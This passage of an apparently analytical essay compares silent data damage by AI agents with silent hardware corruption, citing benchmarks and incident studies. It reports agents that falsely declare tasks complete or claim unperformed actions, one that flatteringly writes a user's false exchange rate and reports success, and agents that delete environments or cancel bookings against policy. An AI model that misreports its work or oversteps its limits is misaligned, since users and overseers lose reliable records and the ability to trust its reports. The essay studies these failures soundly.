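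Requests written in ordinary language are also hard to fit into these schemes, because every scheme above defines a failure as a departure from what the system should do, and a request may not fully say what that is. For example, a request to correct a customer's country does not mention taxes, and its wording is the same whether or not the customer has an exemption certificate. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on coding agents in production, describes a related problem called authority drift, in which an agent takes a broad objective as permission to change things outside its task. In principle, both cases are specification faults. But developers usually write a program's specification once and can review it, while an agent receives a new one with every request, often from someone who has never seen the database.

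Voting among copies is a popular way to make agents more reliable, so it matters that copies tend to fail alike. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes using 2*f* + 1 copies to tolerate *f* wrong ones, arguing that a model's mistakes resemble crashes because they are not malicious. The comparison is doubtful, since a mistaken agent gives a wrong answer, whereas a crashed server gives none. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent that answers wrongly as Byzantine even if it follows the protocol. Even so, 2*f* + 1 copies can be enough if a reliable program collects every answer, because *f* + 1 correct answers outvote *f* wrong ones.

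However, that calculation doesn't estimate how often more than *f* copies go wrong together. Suppose five agents each make a certain mistake 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, three or more of them will make it together about 0.12% of the time. If they always make it together, the figure is 5%, so the four extra agents don't reduce the risk. Real agents fall between these cases. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which collected 1,244 explained failures from 347 test environments, found that related agent configurations shared more types of failure.

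Avižienis and colleagues call failures of this kind common-mode failures. They accept identical copies as a defence against hardware faults, which tend to occur independently, but recommend separately designed copies for repeatable design faults. For agents, the equivalent would be using different models. That would not have helped the charity, because any model given the same request and the same "1 row updated" would have lacked the same information.

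Finally, an agent reports what it has done. *Loop Engineering* lists "self-attested completion" among its failure classes, in which the worker that performed an action declares it successful based on an intermediate signal. In its example, a deployment service accepts a request, and the agent reports success before the new version is serving any traffic. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested agents on repairing faulty services. In 756 of 1,948 failures, the agent declared the repair finished while the service was still outside its required limits.

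In the two-by-two table, the user and the monitor are separate parties. But if a company relies on the agent's own summary, the component that caused the damage is also the monitor. *When Errors Become Narratives* proposes a new class, "fail-plausible", for systems that turn an internal error into a convincing false account. Of its five classes, it treats only this one as specific to language models.

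### Do agents need a class of their own?

Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Shah et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sorted 385 real faults into 34 types and concluded that these faults "differ fundamentally" from those of traditional software. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) is an attempt to connect existing taxonomies to failures in agents' work without replacing them. It draws on 397 failure records from the literature and 1,196 episodes from GitHub.

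*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) adds several classes of fault to the familiar crash, including stale evidence, invented premises, false beliefs that spread from one agent to another, and checkers that approve unsafe actions. Stale evidence is the same as a stale read. The others are useful for describing mistakes in an agent's reasoning, but the invoice example hardly fits any of them, because its agent invented nothing and held no false belief about the country it had changed. Unless the supplier had a checker that approved the write, the new classes add nothing to the description "wrong state transition".

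The opposing view is that agents are simply operators who make mistakes. The 2004 taxonomy supports this view. It defines administrators as "humans or other systems" with the authority to modify a system, so an agent with write access already qualifies. It also has a large class of faults that operators introduce while a system is in use, including wrong configuration settings. In one variety, an operator violates a procedure without realising that this may do damage, which fairly describes what the agent that cancelled the airline reservation did.

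Amazon took this position in a dispute over Kiro, its coding agent. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon's cloud division was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make certain changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that the disruption affected one service in one region. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this explanation, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. The incident shows how people assign blame for an agent's action, but it was an outage rather than silent damage.

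The two accounts are compatible. The excessive access was a vulnerability, and Kiro's decision was the fault that exploited it. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged" cause, so someone has to choose which cause to blame. Amazon chose the excessive access, which its engineers could fix by changing a permission.

The comparison with human operators also rebuts much of the case for a new class, because people too vary from day to day, misread vague instructions and write inaccurate reports about their own work. The old classes are sufficient to describe the effect on stored data, since silent damage is a wrong state transition that leaves a latent error. The comparison is weakest on the independence of reviewers. Organisations guard against operator error by asking a second person to review risky changes, which works because that person may know something the first did not.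 *Loop Engineering* warns that a reviewing agent with the same premises and context as the first may only restate its conclusion. A company that replaces both people with copies of one model may therefore lose most of the protection of review, even though it still follows the procedure.

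## What do studies of silent data corruption in hardware teach, and where does the comparison fail?

Hardware engineers have spent years on a problem that resembles silent damage by agents, which they call silent data corruption (SDC). A defective processor can produce a wrong result without reporting an error, and the program then uses that result as if it were correct. Companies with large data centres have counted their faulty processors and now test for them routinely. Their experience is useful to anyone who runs agents, but only where the two problems are alike.

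### A core that lost files

In 2021, engineers at Meta described an application that was losing data. It ran on Spark, a system that spreads large computations over many machines, and it decompressed files and wrote their contents to a database. Before decompressing a file, it computed the file's size, and if the result was 0, it skipped the file as empty.

For some files, this computation included Int(1.1^53), which means 1.1 to the 53rd power with the digits after the decimal point dropped. The power is about 156.24, so the answer should be 156, but on one machine, a single core (an independent computing unit inside a processor) returned 0. The application therefore treated files with contents as empty and never wrote them. Skipping an empty file is normal, so it raised no error, and the machine's logs were clean. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues,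 2022) describes the visible result as a database with missing rows.

The engineers worked backwards from those rows and traced the missing files to one machine. The failures there looked random because the application was spreading its work over many cores. When the engineers restricted it to one core at a time, the failures became consistent, occurring only on core 59 and only for certain numbers. That core correctly computed Int(1.1^52) as 142, but it computed Int(1.1^107) as 32,809 instead of 26,854. A check for empty files would have missed that error.

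The charity's tax bill came about in a similar way, because a program that worked correctly relied on a wrong value.

Meta's engineers later tested hundreds of thousands of machines for such faults and found hundreds of faulty processors. Dixit and colleagues put the rate at about one device in a thousand. Earlier studies, which concentrated on errors caused by cosmic rays, had assumed one in a million. The higher figure is the share of processors that are faulty, not the share of results that are wrong. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, cite the same defect rate but note that there was no public data on how often programs in large fleets suffered corruption.

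### How companies search for faulty processors

A typical processor test runs a calculation with a known answer and compares the result. It is hard to find time for such tests on millions of machines that are busy with other work. Dixit and colleagues compare two approaches that Meta uses. Fleetscanner tests machines that are already out of production for maintenance, such as a software upgrade. Ripple runs very short tests alongside a machine's normal work.

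| | Fleetscanner (out of production) | Ripple (in production) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a test | about a minute | about 0.04 seconds |
| Time needed to find the 70% of faults that both can find | about six months | about 15 days |
| Further faults that only this method found | 23% | 7% |

Ripple finds faults faster because it does not wait for maintenance. According to Meta, a machine was tested out of production only about once every 180 days on average, so a new fault could corrupt data for months before the next test. But some faults appear only in long tests that would disrupt a customer's work, and Fleetscanner can run those on an idle machine. Others appear only when a core switches rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work, which long continuous tests do not reproduce.

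The percentages cover a large subset of the defects in one family of processor faults, and the split varies with the type of defect. They are also based only on faults that at least one method found, so they don't show how many faults both methods missed.

A processor that passes a test once may fail later. In one experiment, Dixit and colleagues repeated the same computation on a device every day, and it began to fail after six months. By 2025 Meta had shortened the interval between out-of-production tests to between 45 and 60 days. It had also added Hardware Sentinel, which analyses the errors that ordinary programs raise for patterns that point to a particular core, without running any tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms its test-based methods by 41%.

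### Defects that pass factory tests

Manufacturers test every chip before they sell it, but a test that takes more than a few minutes per chip is usually too expensive. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests missed, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 chips per million corrupt data silently. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine, and newer generations were not clearly better.

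Even a chip known to be defective can appear to work correctly for a long time. In tests of such processors, the median one produced about 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or roughly one every seven weeks. If errors came at a steady rate, an hour of testing would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing that processor's defect.

For one widely used type of server, Google's tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found another 29%, crashes and other signs of trouble led to another 49%, and checks inside important software services caught the remaining 10%. Google sent a small selection of the bad chips to their manufacturers for analysis, and in 36% of cases the manufacturers could not reproduce the fault.

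Finding the cause is hard partly because a faulty instruction does not fail every time. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) turned ordinary programs into processor tests by running many of their instructions twice and comparing the results. This found 39% more defective servers than the checks already built into the programs. On most faulty servers, a given type of instruction worked correctly in nearly all the places where a program used it. When the researchers extracted failing instructions from 14 servers and ran them alone with the same inputs, the error recurred on only one server. On the rest, the failure seems to have depended on what the processor had been doing just beforehand.

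These results support using tests that resemble real work. *PinDrop* (Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) is a study of silent corruption in a large fleet. According to Vavelidou and colleagues, it similarly recommends continuous testing with many kinds of complex test, because simple synthetic tests do not easily imitate how real programs use a processor.

### ByteDance's faulty GPUs

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trains AI models on clusters of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 of these GPUs that silently corrupted data. Engineers usually look for such GPUs with a microbenchmark, a small program that repeats one operation, such as multiplying large matrices. At ByteDance, microbenchmarks missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

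In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved checkpoint on the same cluster. In six of them, the loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall during training, suddenly jumped at different steps. The other four runs showed nothing unusual. A software bug would normally have caused a jump at the same step in every run, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected machines offline.

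The faults varied widely in how often they appeared. When the researchers replayed the work that had triggered the alarm, some GPUs produced errors every time and others about once in 100 million replays. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% emerged around a year after the GPU entered service.

ByteDance's remedy, SDCHunter, repeats the exact training work that went wrong, in these steps:

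1. It divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same model, checkpoint and data.
2. At certain points, each half computes a short signature of its intermediate results.
3. If the signatures differ, SDCHunter identifies the group of machines responsible, and training resumes without them.
4. It then replays the work on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and compares every intermediate result to find the faulty GPU.

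The comparison works only if healthy GPUs produce identical results down to the last bit, which training software does not normally guarantee. ByteDance had to keep the random numbers, the order of additions and the order of messages between machines constant, and measured almost no loss of speed as a result.

SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs. It scored 100% in the researchers' comparison on real faults, but the 40 devices tested appear to be the ones it had already found, so a perfect score was nearly guaranteed. Its 91% score on errors the researchers planted is a fairer measure. The standard tools' weak results are still informative, because the devices had real defects and the best offline tool caught 37.5% of them.

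### What carries over to agents

A clean log is weak evidence that hardware is healthy. On ByteDance's faulty GPUs, error reports, performance counters and temperature readings looked the same as on healthy ones. A log that contains only success messages is similarly weak evidence that an agent has done no damage, for the reason explained earlier with Bayes' rule.

Logs can still help if someone looks for indirect signs. Mitra and colleagues describe a rule that Google uses to find suspect cores. The rule flags a core when at least 80% of a machine's crashes in the kernel, the central part of the operating system, happen on that core. There must be at least five such crashes within 30 days, and they must begin in at least three different functions, because repeated crashes in one function suggest a software bug. More than 70% of the flagged cores turned out to corrupt data silently.

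But this approach only works when a fault sometimes causes a crash. When Zheng and colleagues applied Hardware Sentinel to ByteDance's GPUs, it caught only 17.5% of the defective ones. A wrong tax category never causes a crash. A similar method might work for agents that make both visible and invisible errors. If one tool accounts for most of the failed jobs and customer complaints in a month, its apparently successful writes are worth checking.

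Both kinds of fault also depend on the data. Core 59 handled the 52nd power correctly but failed on the 53rd. Similarly, the supplier's agent could change the country for a thousand customers who have no exemption certificates and leave every account correct. A test on typical customers would pass, as ByteDance's microbenchmarks did, because it would not include the case that fails. In *ITHICA*, even the right input was often not enough to reproduce a hardware fault. Likewise, a test on a customer with a certificate will miss a lost update unless another program also writes at the wrong moment.

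ByteDance's method of replaying the real work suggests a way to investigate such incidents. An investigator who has the agent's tool calls can repeat just the write on a restored copy of the database, where the tax rule will run again. Repeating the whole task is unreliable because the agent may choose different actions on a second run. For faults that depend on timing, the investigator would also need to replay the other programs' writes in their original order.

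The most important practical lesson is to search for damage before anyone complains. Meta tests processors that show no symptoms, and repeats the tests because an earlier pass is weak evidence that a processor works now. An organisation that uses agents would likewise have to check its stored data on a schedule, including records whose writes all reported success. It would also need to know what a correct record looks like, and hardware engineers have a large advantage here.

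### Checksums confirm only what someone wrote

Computers have a standard defence against corrupted storage. When a program writes a value *v*, the storage system computes a short number from it, called a checksum, and keeps both. On a later read, the system computes the checksum of the value now on the disk, *v′*, and tests whether

*h*(*v′*) = *h*(*v*)

where *h* is the function that computes the checksum. If the disk has changed even one bit, the two numbers will almost certainly differ.

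In the invoice example, the tax rule wrote "standard", so *v* is "standard". The disk still holds "standard", so the test passes every time. The formula does not include the right value, "exempt". Checksums can show that a table has changed since yesterday, but they also differ after every legitimate change.

Checksums have a similar limitation in hardware. They would not have helped with core 59, because the application never wrote the missing files and there was nothing to check. ByteDance's GPUs had error-correcting memory, which works on a related principle, but the faults were in the arithmetic circuits, and the memory cannot detect that a number was already wrong when it was stored.

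Hardware engineers can get around this by repeating the calculation on another processor. Every healthy processor gives 156 for Int(1.1^53). Mitra and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define silent corruption, which occurs when a program ends normally but its output differs from that of an error-free run.

By that definition, nothing went wrong with the charity's account, because a run on perfect hardware would also end with the category "standard". A checker needs the rule about certificates to find such a mistake.

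### Comparing copies that make the same mistake

Repeating a calculation catches an error only if the copies disagree. Let *ρ* be the probability that a second copy makes the same error as the first, given that the first has made it. A comparison of the two then catches this share of the first copy's errors:

1 − *ρ*

For processors, *ρ* is tiny. If one in a thousand is defective and the defects are independent, the second processor will be healthy 99.9% of the time, and even a defective one would probably give a different wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparison could not resolve the fault if every copy suffered the same corruption at once, and that engineers would then have to fall back on machines already known to be good. They consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently.

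The *ITHICA* tests work because a faulty processor often gives different results when it executes the same instruction twice. In 24% of the errors that Vavelidou and colleagues detected on a group of confirmed-defective servers, both executions gave wrong but different results.

For the charity, *ρ* is 1, because every agent would have proposed the same change of country. A vote also has to happen before the write, because three agents should not each make the change on the live database. At that point there are only the proposed changes to compare, because the tax rule has not yet run.

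Voting can still catch mistakes that vary from run to run, such as a misread digit in an account number. But the shared failures described earlier suggest that related agents' errors are not independent, so we can't assume the 99.9% figure from hardware applies to them.

### A bad core can be replaced

Engineers stop using a processor once they find that it is defective. Google promptly takes such chips out of service and sends fewer than a tenth of them for detailed analysis. This works because the fault is in the chip, so replacing the chip ends the problem even if nobody learns the cause. Replacement does not repair the data that the chip has already corrupted, and Mitra and colleagues list that repair as a separate and costly job.

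If the supplier replaced its agent with a newer model or a person, the same damage would occur the next time a customer with a certificate changed country. Someone has to work out that the tax rule is to blame and then fix it. Other errors do come from the model. A model that habitually ignores error messages is a bad component in much the same sense as core 59, and a better model may fix the problem. But an agent's reliability can also depend on the task. It may correct addresses without trouble and still cancel reservations against company policy, in which case the company could remove its access to cancellations and let it keep doing its other tasks.

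Hardware defects are also easier to find because they are permanent. A defective chip will err again, so a test has many opportunities to catch it, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the chip. Mitra et al. and Vavelidou et al. therefore both suggest checking only some of a processor's work. Spot checks on an agent's writes can reveal a recurring cause such as the tax rule. They are much less useful for catching a single misunderstanding of an unusual request, because that mistake may happen only once, in a write that isn't checked.

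## How often do agents leave a wrong state behind without an error?

No source gives a rate of silent damage by agents for production systems as a whole. The existing figures cover only tests on selected tasks and collections of public incidents. By contrast, Meta and Google can estimate how many of their processors are faulty because they test machines that show no symptoms.

### Shares, counts and rates

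A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known correct outcomes, so researchers can count every run that ends in a wrong state, including runs in which nothing looked wrong to the agent. They may divide that count by all runs or by failed runs only, and the second method gives a higher percentage. Both percentages depend on the choice of tasks, and some benchmarks, such as Gupta and colleagues' ServiceNow tests, use tasks designed to cause trouble.

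Incident counts include only the cases that people noticed and made public. They are evidence that these failures happen, but they can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many actions the agents took in total. The personal-assistant study reported 22 incidents in eight weeks, which gives a rate per week but not per write.

A company deciding whether to give an agent write access would want to know the rate per action:

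rate = silently damaging writes ÷ all writes

A company could measure its own rate by drawing a random sample of writes that were reported as successful and having someone check the resulting state against its rules. If the checker would catch any damage and found none in 3,000 writes, the company could be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If its agents make 50,000 writes a day, up to 50 of them could still be damaging.

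### The 78% figure

In the best-known result, 78% of an agent's observed failures left the database wrong although no tool had returned an error. Reddy and colleagues tested the agent on the simulated airline, using gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to run the agent and a second model to play the customer. The agent attempted each of 50 customer-service tasks five times and failed in 176 of the 250 runs, or about 70%.

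The failure rate was about the same in a repeat with 750 new runs, where the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 29.6% at first. But its results on individual tasks varied, and it completed only four of the 50 tasks correctly in all five attempts.

The 78% figure is the share of silent failures for one model in one simulated airline with policy-permissive tools, not for agents in general. In the simulated shop, many of the same mistakes produce an error. The researchers found that bad calls also usually returned errors on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use. They did not publish the share of silent failures for either, but it would presumably be much lower.

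The airline tasks also pressure the agent to break rules. In one, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation, and agents without extra safeguards handled it correctly in at most one of 16 runs. The researchers looked for a second independent benchmark that combined permissive tools with tasks of this kind and found none. The closest, a simulated office called WorkBench, seldom led agents to break a rule.

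The share of all runs that ended in silent failure is lower than 78%. It is about 55%, or 137 of the original 250 runs, if the percentage was calculated from those runs. Some of these may not involve damage, since a database can also be wrong because the agent left out a change it should have made. The paper does not separate the two cases. Narrower evidence comes from 250 further runs, in which fixed checks in front of the tools rejected at least one write in 83 runs, although some of those rejections were mistaken.

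With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the agent did better, succeeding in 61.2% of runs, but the same checks still rejected at least one write in 43 of the 250 runs. The researchers did not repeat this experiment or report what share of GPT-5.2's failures was silent.

### Documents that degrade over many edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested a different kind of work. Their benchmark at Microsoft Research, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. It measures damage through pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one example, the document is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation:

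1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files by category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and merges them back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original.

If *s* is the original and *ŝ* is the reconstruction, the score is their similarity, sim(*s*, *ŝ*), which equals 1 when all the content is preserved. The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply. Each test runs ten such round trips in a row, or 20 edits.

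The method doesn't need a reference answer for each edit, so it could cover many fields. But a model could score perfectly by changing nothing, so the researchers had to check separately that the models were attempting the edits.

All 19 models lost content. The table shows the three best models' scores out of 100. A large error is a drop of at least ten points in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large error within 2 edits | Runs with a large error within 20 edits |
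|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |

These three lost 25% on average, and all 19 together lost about half. The loss was uneven. Large errors account for about 80% of it, and many runs had no large errors. If every round trip had carried the same independent risk, GPT-5.4's 13.9% would have grown to about 78% after ten round trips. It grew to only 55.2%, which suggests that some documents or edits are much riskier than others. Someone who checks the first few edits and finds them perfect may therefore trust the model too much.

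Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the strongest mostly kept the content but introduced errors. A wrong amount in a complete ledger is harder to spot than a missing page.

Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98 on it after 20 edits. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work at that score, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached in only 11 of the 52 fields. They point out that models do best in structured fields, where a program can check answers during training. A coding agent's good results are therefore weak evidence that the same model will keep a set of accounts intact.

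However, DELEGATE-52 does not test hidden state, because the model received the full text of every document it had to edit and wrote the errors itself. The study shows that models can corrupt visible content without anyone noticing. In the invoice example, by contrast, the changed tax category never appeared in anything the agent read or wrote.

### Objections to the document study

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with the tools, losing a further six points on average, although GPT-5.4 lost only about three.

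In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading and writing whole files is the same round trip "with an extra step". His objection overlooks that the models could also run code, but it is partly valid because GPT-5.4 used only the file-writing tool for 49% of its edits. Many coding agents have a tool that replaces only a chosen passage, so it cannot damage the rest of the file by retyping it.

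Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 in response to the wider discussion, calls the benchmark a stress test. It says the benchmark's simple tools do not represent commercial systems, which may add checks and human review. Microsoft sells such systems, but the original paper had already described its tools as basic. The response also notes that the study did not measure whether users got what they wanted.

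### Results with newer models

The document scores are probably out of date for the best current models. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and 16 months later GPT-5.4 scored 71.5. All three leading developers have since released stronger models. Later benchmarks show that the problem persists, but they use different tasks and measures, so they can't show how far the 25% has fallen.

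*DocOps* (2026) tested agents on complex office documents. The agents often lost track of hidden sheets or made edits that looked right locally but broke formulas or validation rules. These failures are closer to hidden-state damage, because an agent can read back the cell it changed and still miss the damage to a sheet it never opened.

Agents can damage a Word file in a similar way, since it is a compressed folder of linked text files. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent unpacks the folder, edits one file correctly and repacks the folder. But the software library it uses may rename labels that other parts of the document still refer to. Word may then refuse to open the document or silently discard the changes.

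A model can also store a wrong value because a user insists on it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond to false accusations that their work is wrong. In one task, a user claimed that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, the approved rate was 0.92 and only an external feed could show a later change. GPT-5.6-Sol had a second agent write 0.88 to the file, checked that nothing else had changed, and told the user that the file now matched the live rate. All the checks passed because they compared the file with the user's claim. GPT-5.6-Sol followed a pattern the paper calls "confessed destructive correction" in about 35% of its runs. The test was built around false accusations, so this percentage doesn't show how often the pattern occurs in ordinary work.

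### Collections of incidents

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public problem reports filed by users) about 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which issues looked relevant, then people read the remaining 789 and confirmed 547 failures during ordinary work.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the data-security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) searched more broadly. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 cases of damage, 188 of which involved no attacker.

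| | Coding-assistant issues | Security vendor's count |
|---|---|---|
| Records collected | 16,586 | 7,246 |
| Confirmed cases | 547 | 188 without an attacker |
| Deletion or destruction | 134 | 65 |
| Data corruption or "silent integrity failure" | 10 | 23 |

In both collections, deletions far outnumber quiet corruption, but the categories are not equivalent and neither matches silent damage exactly. Al Hasan and Biswas define data corruption as any change that breaks an application without deleting its data. In their example, a coding agent's own file-writing tool stripped bytes from certain special characters, so even a correct edit request from the model could corrupt the file.

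The collection contains more than ten quiet failures, because some have other labels. In 86 incidents, for example, an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, such as restoring a configuration file that stayed changed. The study's severity scale rates silent degradation three out of five and irreversible harm five, so a reader who looks only at the most serious incidents will see even fewer quiet ones.

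Cyera's category is broader still, because it includes records the agent invented and test results it faked. Cyera sells products that monitor AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. It describes the 188 cases as harm to organisations, but its examples include a private user's wiped hard drive and another user's cryptocurrency account. Its three main categories add up to 218, so it apparently counted some cases more than once.

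Neither collection can be used to estimate a failure rate. Over 65% of the incidents in the GitHub study happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, but that may only mean people often use agents for those jobs. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate the chance of failure per task. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. More people were using agents by then, so the number of cases could have risen even if each action had become safer. Adding the two totals could count some incidents twice, because both collections draw on reports about Claude Code.

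### Cases that came to light later

There are few well-documented cases of an agent corrupting business records and someone discovering the damage weeks later. The clearest long delay in these collections involves a configuration mistake. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset, which Al Hasan and Biswas put at 35 megabytes. The agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large companies, duplicated some existing services and gave no warning. The setup worked throughout, so the developer learned of the mistake only six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

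*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a smaller case from Reddit. An agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that one of them still behaved as before because nothing called its new function. Both accounts rely on what the user reported.

### Why public records favour deletions

Damage reaches a public collection only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and publishes it:

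public cases = actual cases × P(noticed) × P(traced, if noticed) × P(published, if traced)

When an agent deletes files, people usually notice and can trace the deletion to the agent, since the command is often still on the screen. But if an agent enters the wrong tax category, the error may go unnoticed for weeks, and the person who finds it may blame a clerk or an old bug.

Differences of this kind can reverse the ranking. Suppose people notice 90% of deletions and trace 90% of those to an agent, but notice only 30% of quiet corruption and trace 30% of that. If they publish one in ten of the cases they trace of either kind, Cyera's 65 deletions would represent about 800 actual cases, and its 23 silent failures about 2,600. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example shows only that the public ratio of deletions to corruption can't be taken as the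 true ratio.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about damage they have already repaired. Halamish and Tokarev expect leaked secrets and excessive permissions to be heavily underreported for this reason, and because some organisations never notice them. The same reasoning applies to corrupted records.

Mittal and colleagues found some evidence that public complaints are a poor guide to which failures users experience. They sorted failures described in 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 types, then showed written examples to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. How often a type appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many users recognised it (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Unprompted memory was also a poor guide, since only about half the participants described a specific failure when asked for an example without any prompt.

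Participants also expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice. This is opinion, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, but it fits the concern about silent corruption. Even a careful survey, like the public record, leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

Timing also biases Cyera's count toward damage that people notice quickly, because most of its cases date from the six months before the count ended in May 2026. Someone whose database disappeared in April would have known at once, but a record that an agent corrupted that month might not have caused any trouble before the count ended.

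## Do agents notice the damage, and would seeing more state help?

An agent that noticed its own damage could report it long before a customer complained. Researchers usually test whether agents notice by making a tool malfunction and recording what the agent does next.

### Loud and quiet faults

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used a layer of software between agents and their tools to inject one fault per trial. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and took several steps in simulated systems, such as a travel-booking service and a trading platform. Six models attempted them, one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

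Three of the four faults were loud, meaning the tool returned an error because it timed out, was no longer available, or had a renamed parameter. The fourth fault was quiet. The tool returned a result in the right form with a wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another model, given no information about whether there was a fault, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgement matched a human's in 86% of the 92 trials that both assessed.

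Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the fault never took effect.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result, with no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents often raised concerns when nothing was wrong, so a concern is weak evidence of a quiet fault. If one result in fifty has a quiet fault, then by Bayes' rule a concern raises the chance of a fault from 2% to about 4.3%, and the absence of a concern lowers it to about 1.1%.

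The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the difference was clear only for Qwen. They changed their next action more often, but this did not improve their recovery. Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for quiet faults barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

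The quiet fault changed only the value the tool returned and left the stored data intact. In the invoice example, the tool's message was accurate but the stored data was damaged. A false value often contains a clue, such as a fuel level higher than the tank can hold. "1 row updated" contains none, because a harmless write returns the same message. The 58.8% is therefore too optimistic as a guide to silent damage, and the 26.8% for correct results is the better comparison.

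### Prompts that warn about faulty tools

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, ran a similar test called ToolMaze on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured whether agents recovered by trying again, switching to another tool or stopping when no route was left. Agents recovered from wrong values about 37 percentage points less often than from explicit errors, even when the prompt warned them about faulty tools. The researchers deliberately used wrong values that were easy to spot, such as a negative price or a confirmed booking with no booking number.

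The warning in ToolMaze's prompt helped, unlike Kraishan's. When wrong values occurred only on the first call, it raised Sonnet 4.6's recovery rate from 5% to 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 8% to 55%. The results are not directly comparable, because Kraishan measured noticing and ToolMaze measured recovery. ToolMaze's prompt was also more specific, telling agents to look for missing fields, implausible values and wrong types, and to stop and report any step they could not complete. Kraishan tried the shorter instruction on only one pair of models.

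Neither prompt would have helped the supplier's agent, because the response it received had no missing field or implausible value.

### Evidence that agents do not act on

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested faults that left no clue in the response. Agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. In one type of fault, the catalogue ignored a condition and returned a plausible count that was too high. The agent could not inspect the records, but it could ask further questions and compare the answers. For any two conditions *A* and *B*, the counts should satisfy

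*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose a catalogue holds 100 human tissue samples. The counts of liver and non-liver samples must add up to 100. If the catalogue ignores the tissue filter, it returns 100 for each, and the sum is 200.

The table gives the percentage of faulty runs that ended in a wrong count. For the runs in the middle column, a program ran this check and warned the agent that the count had failed it.

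| Model | No safeguard | Automatic warning | Agent told to run the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models (average) | 74.0% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.9% |

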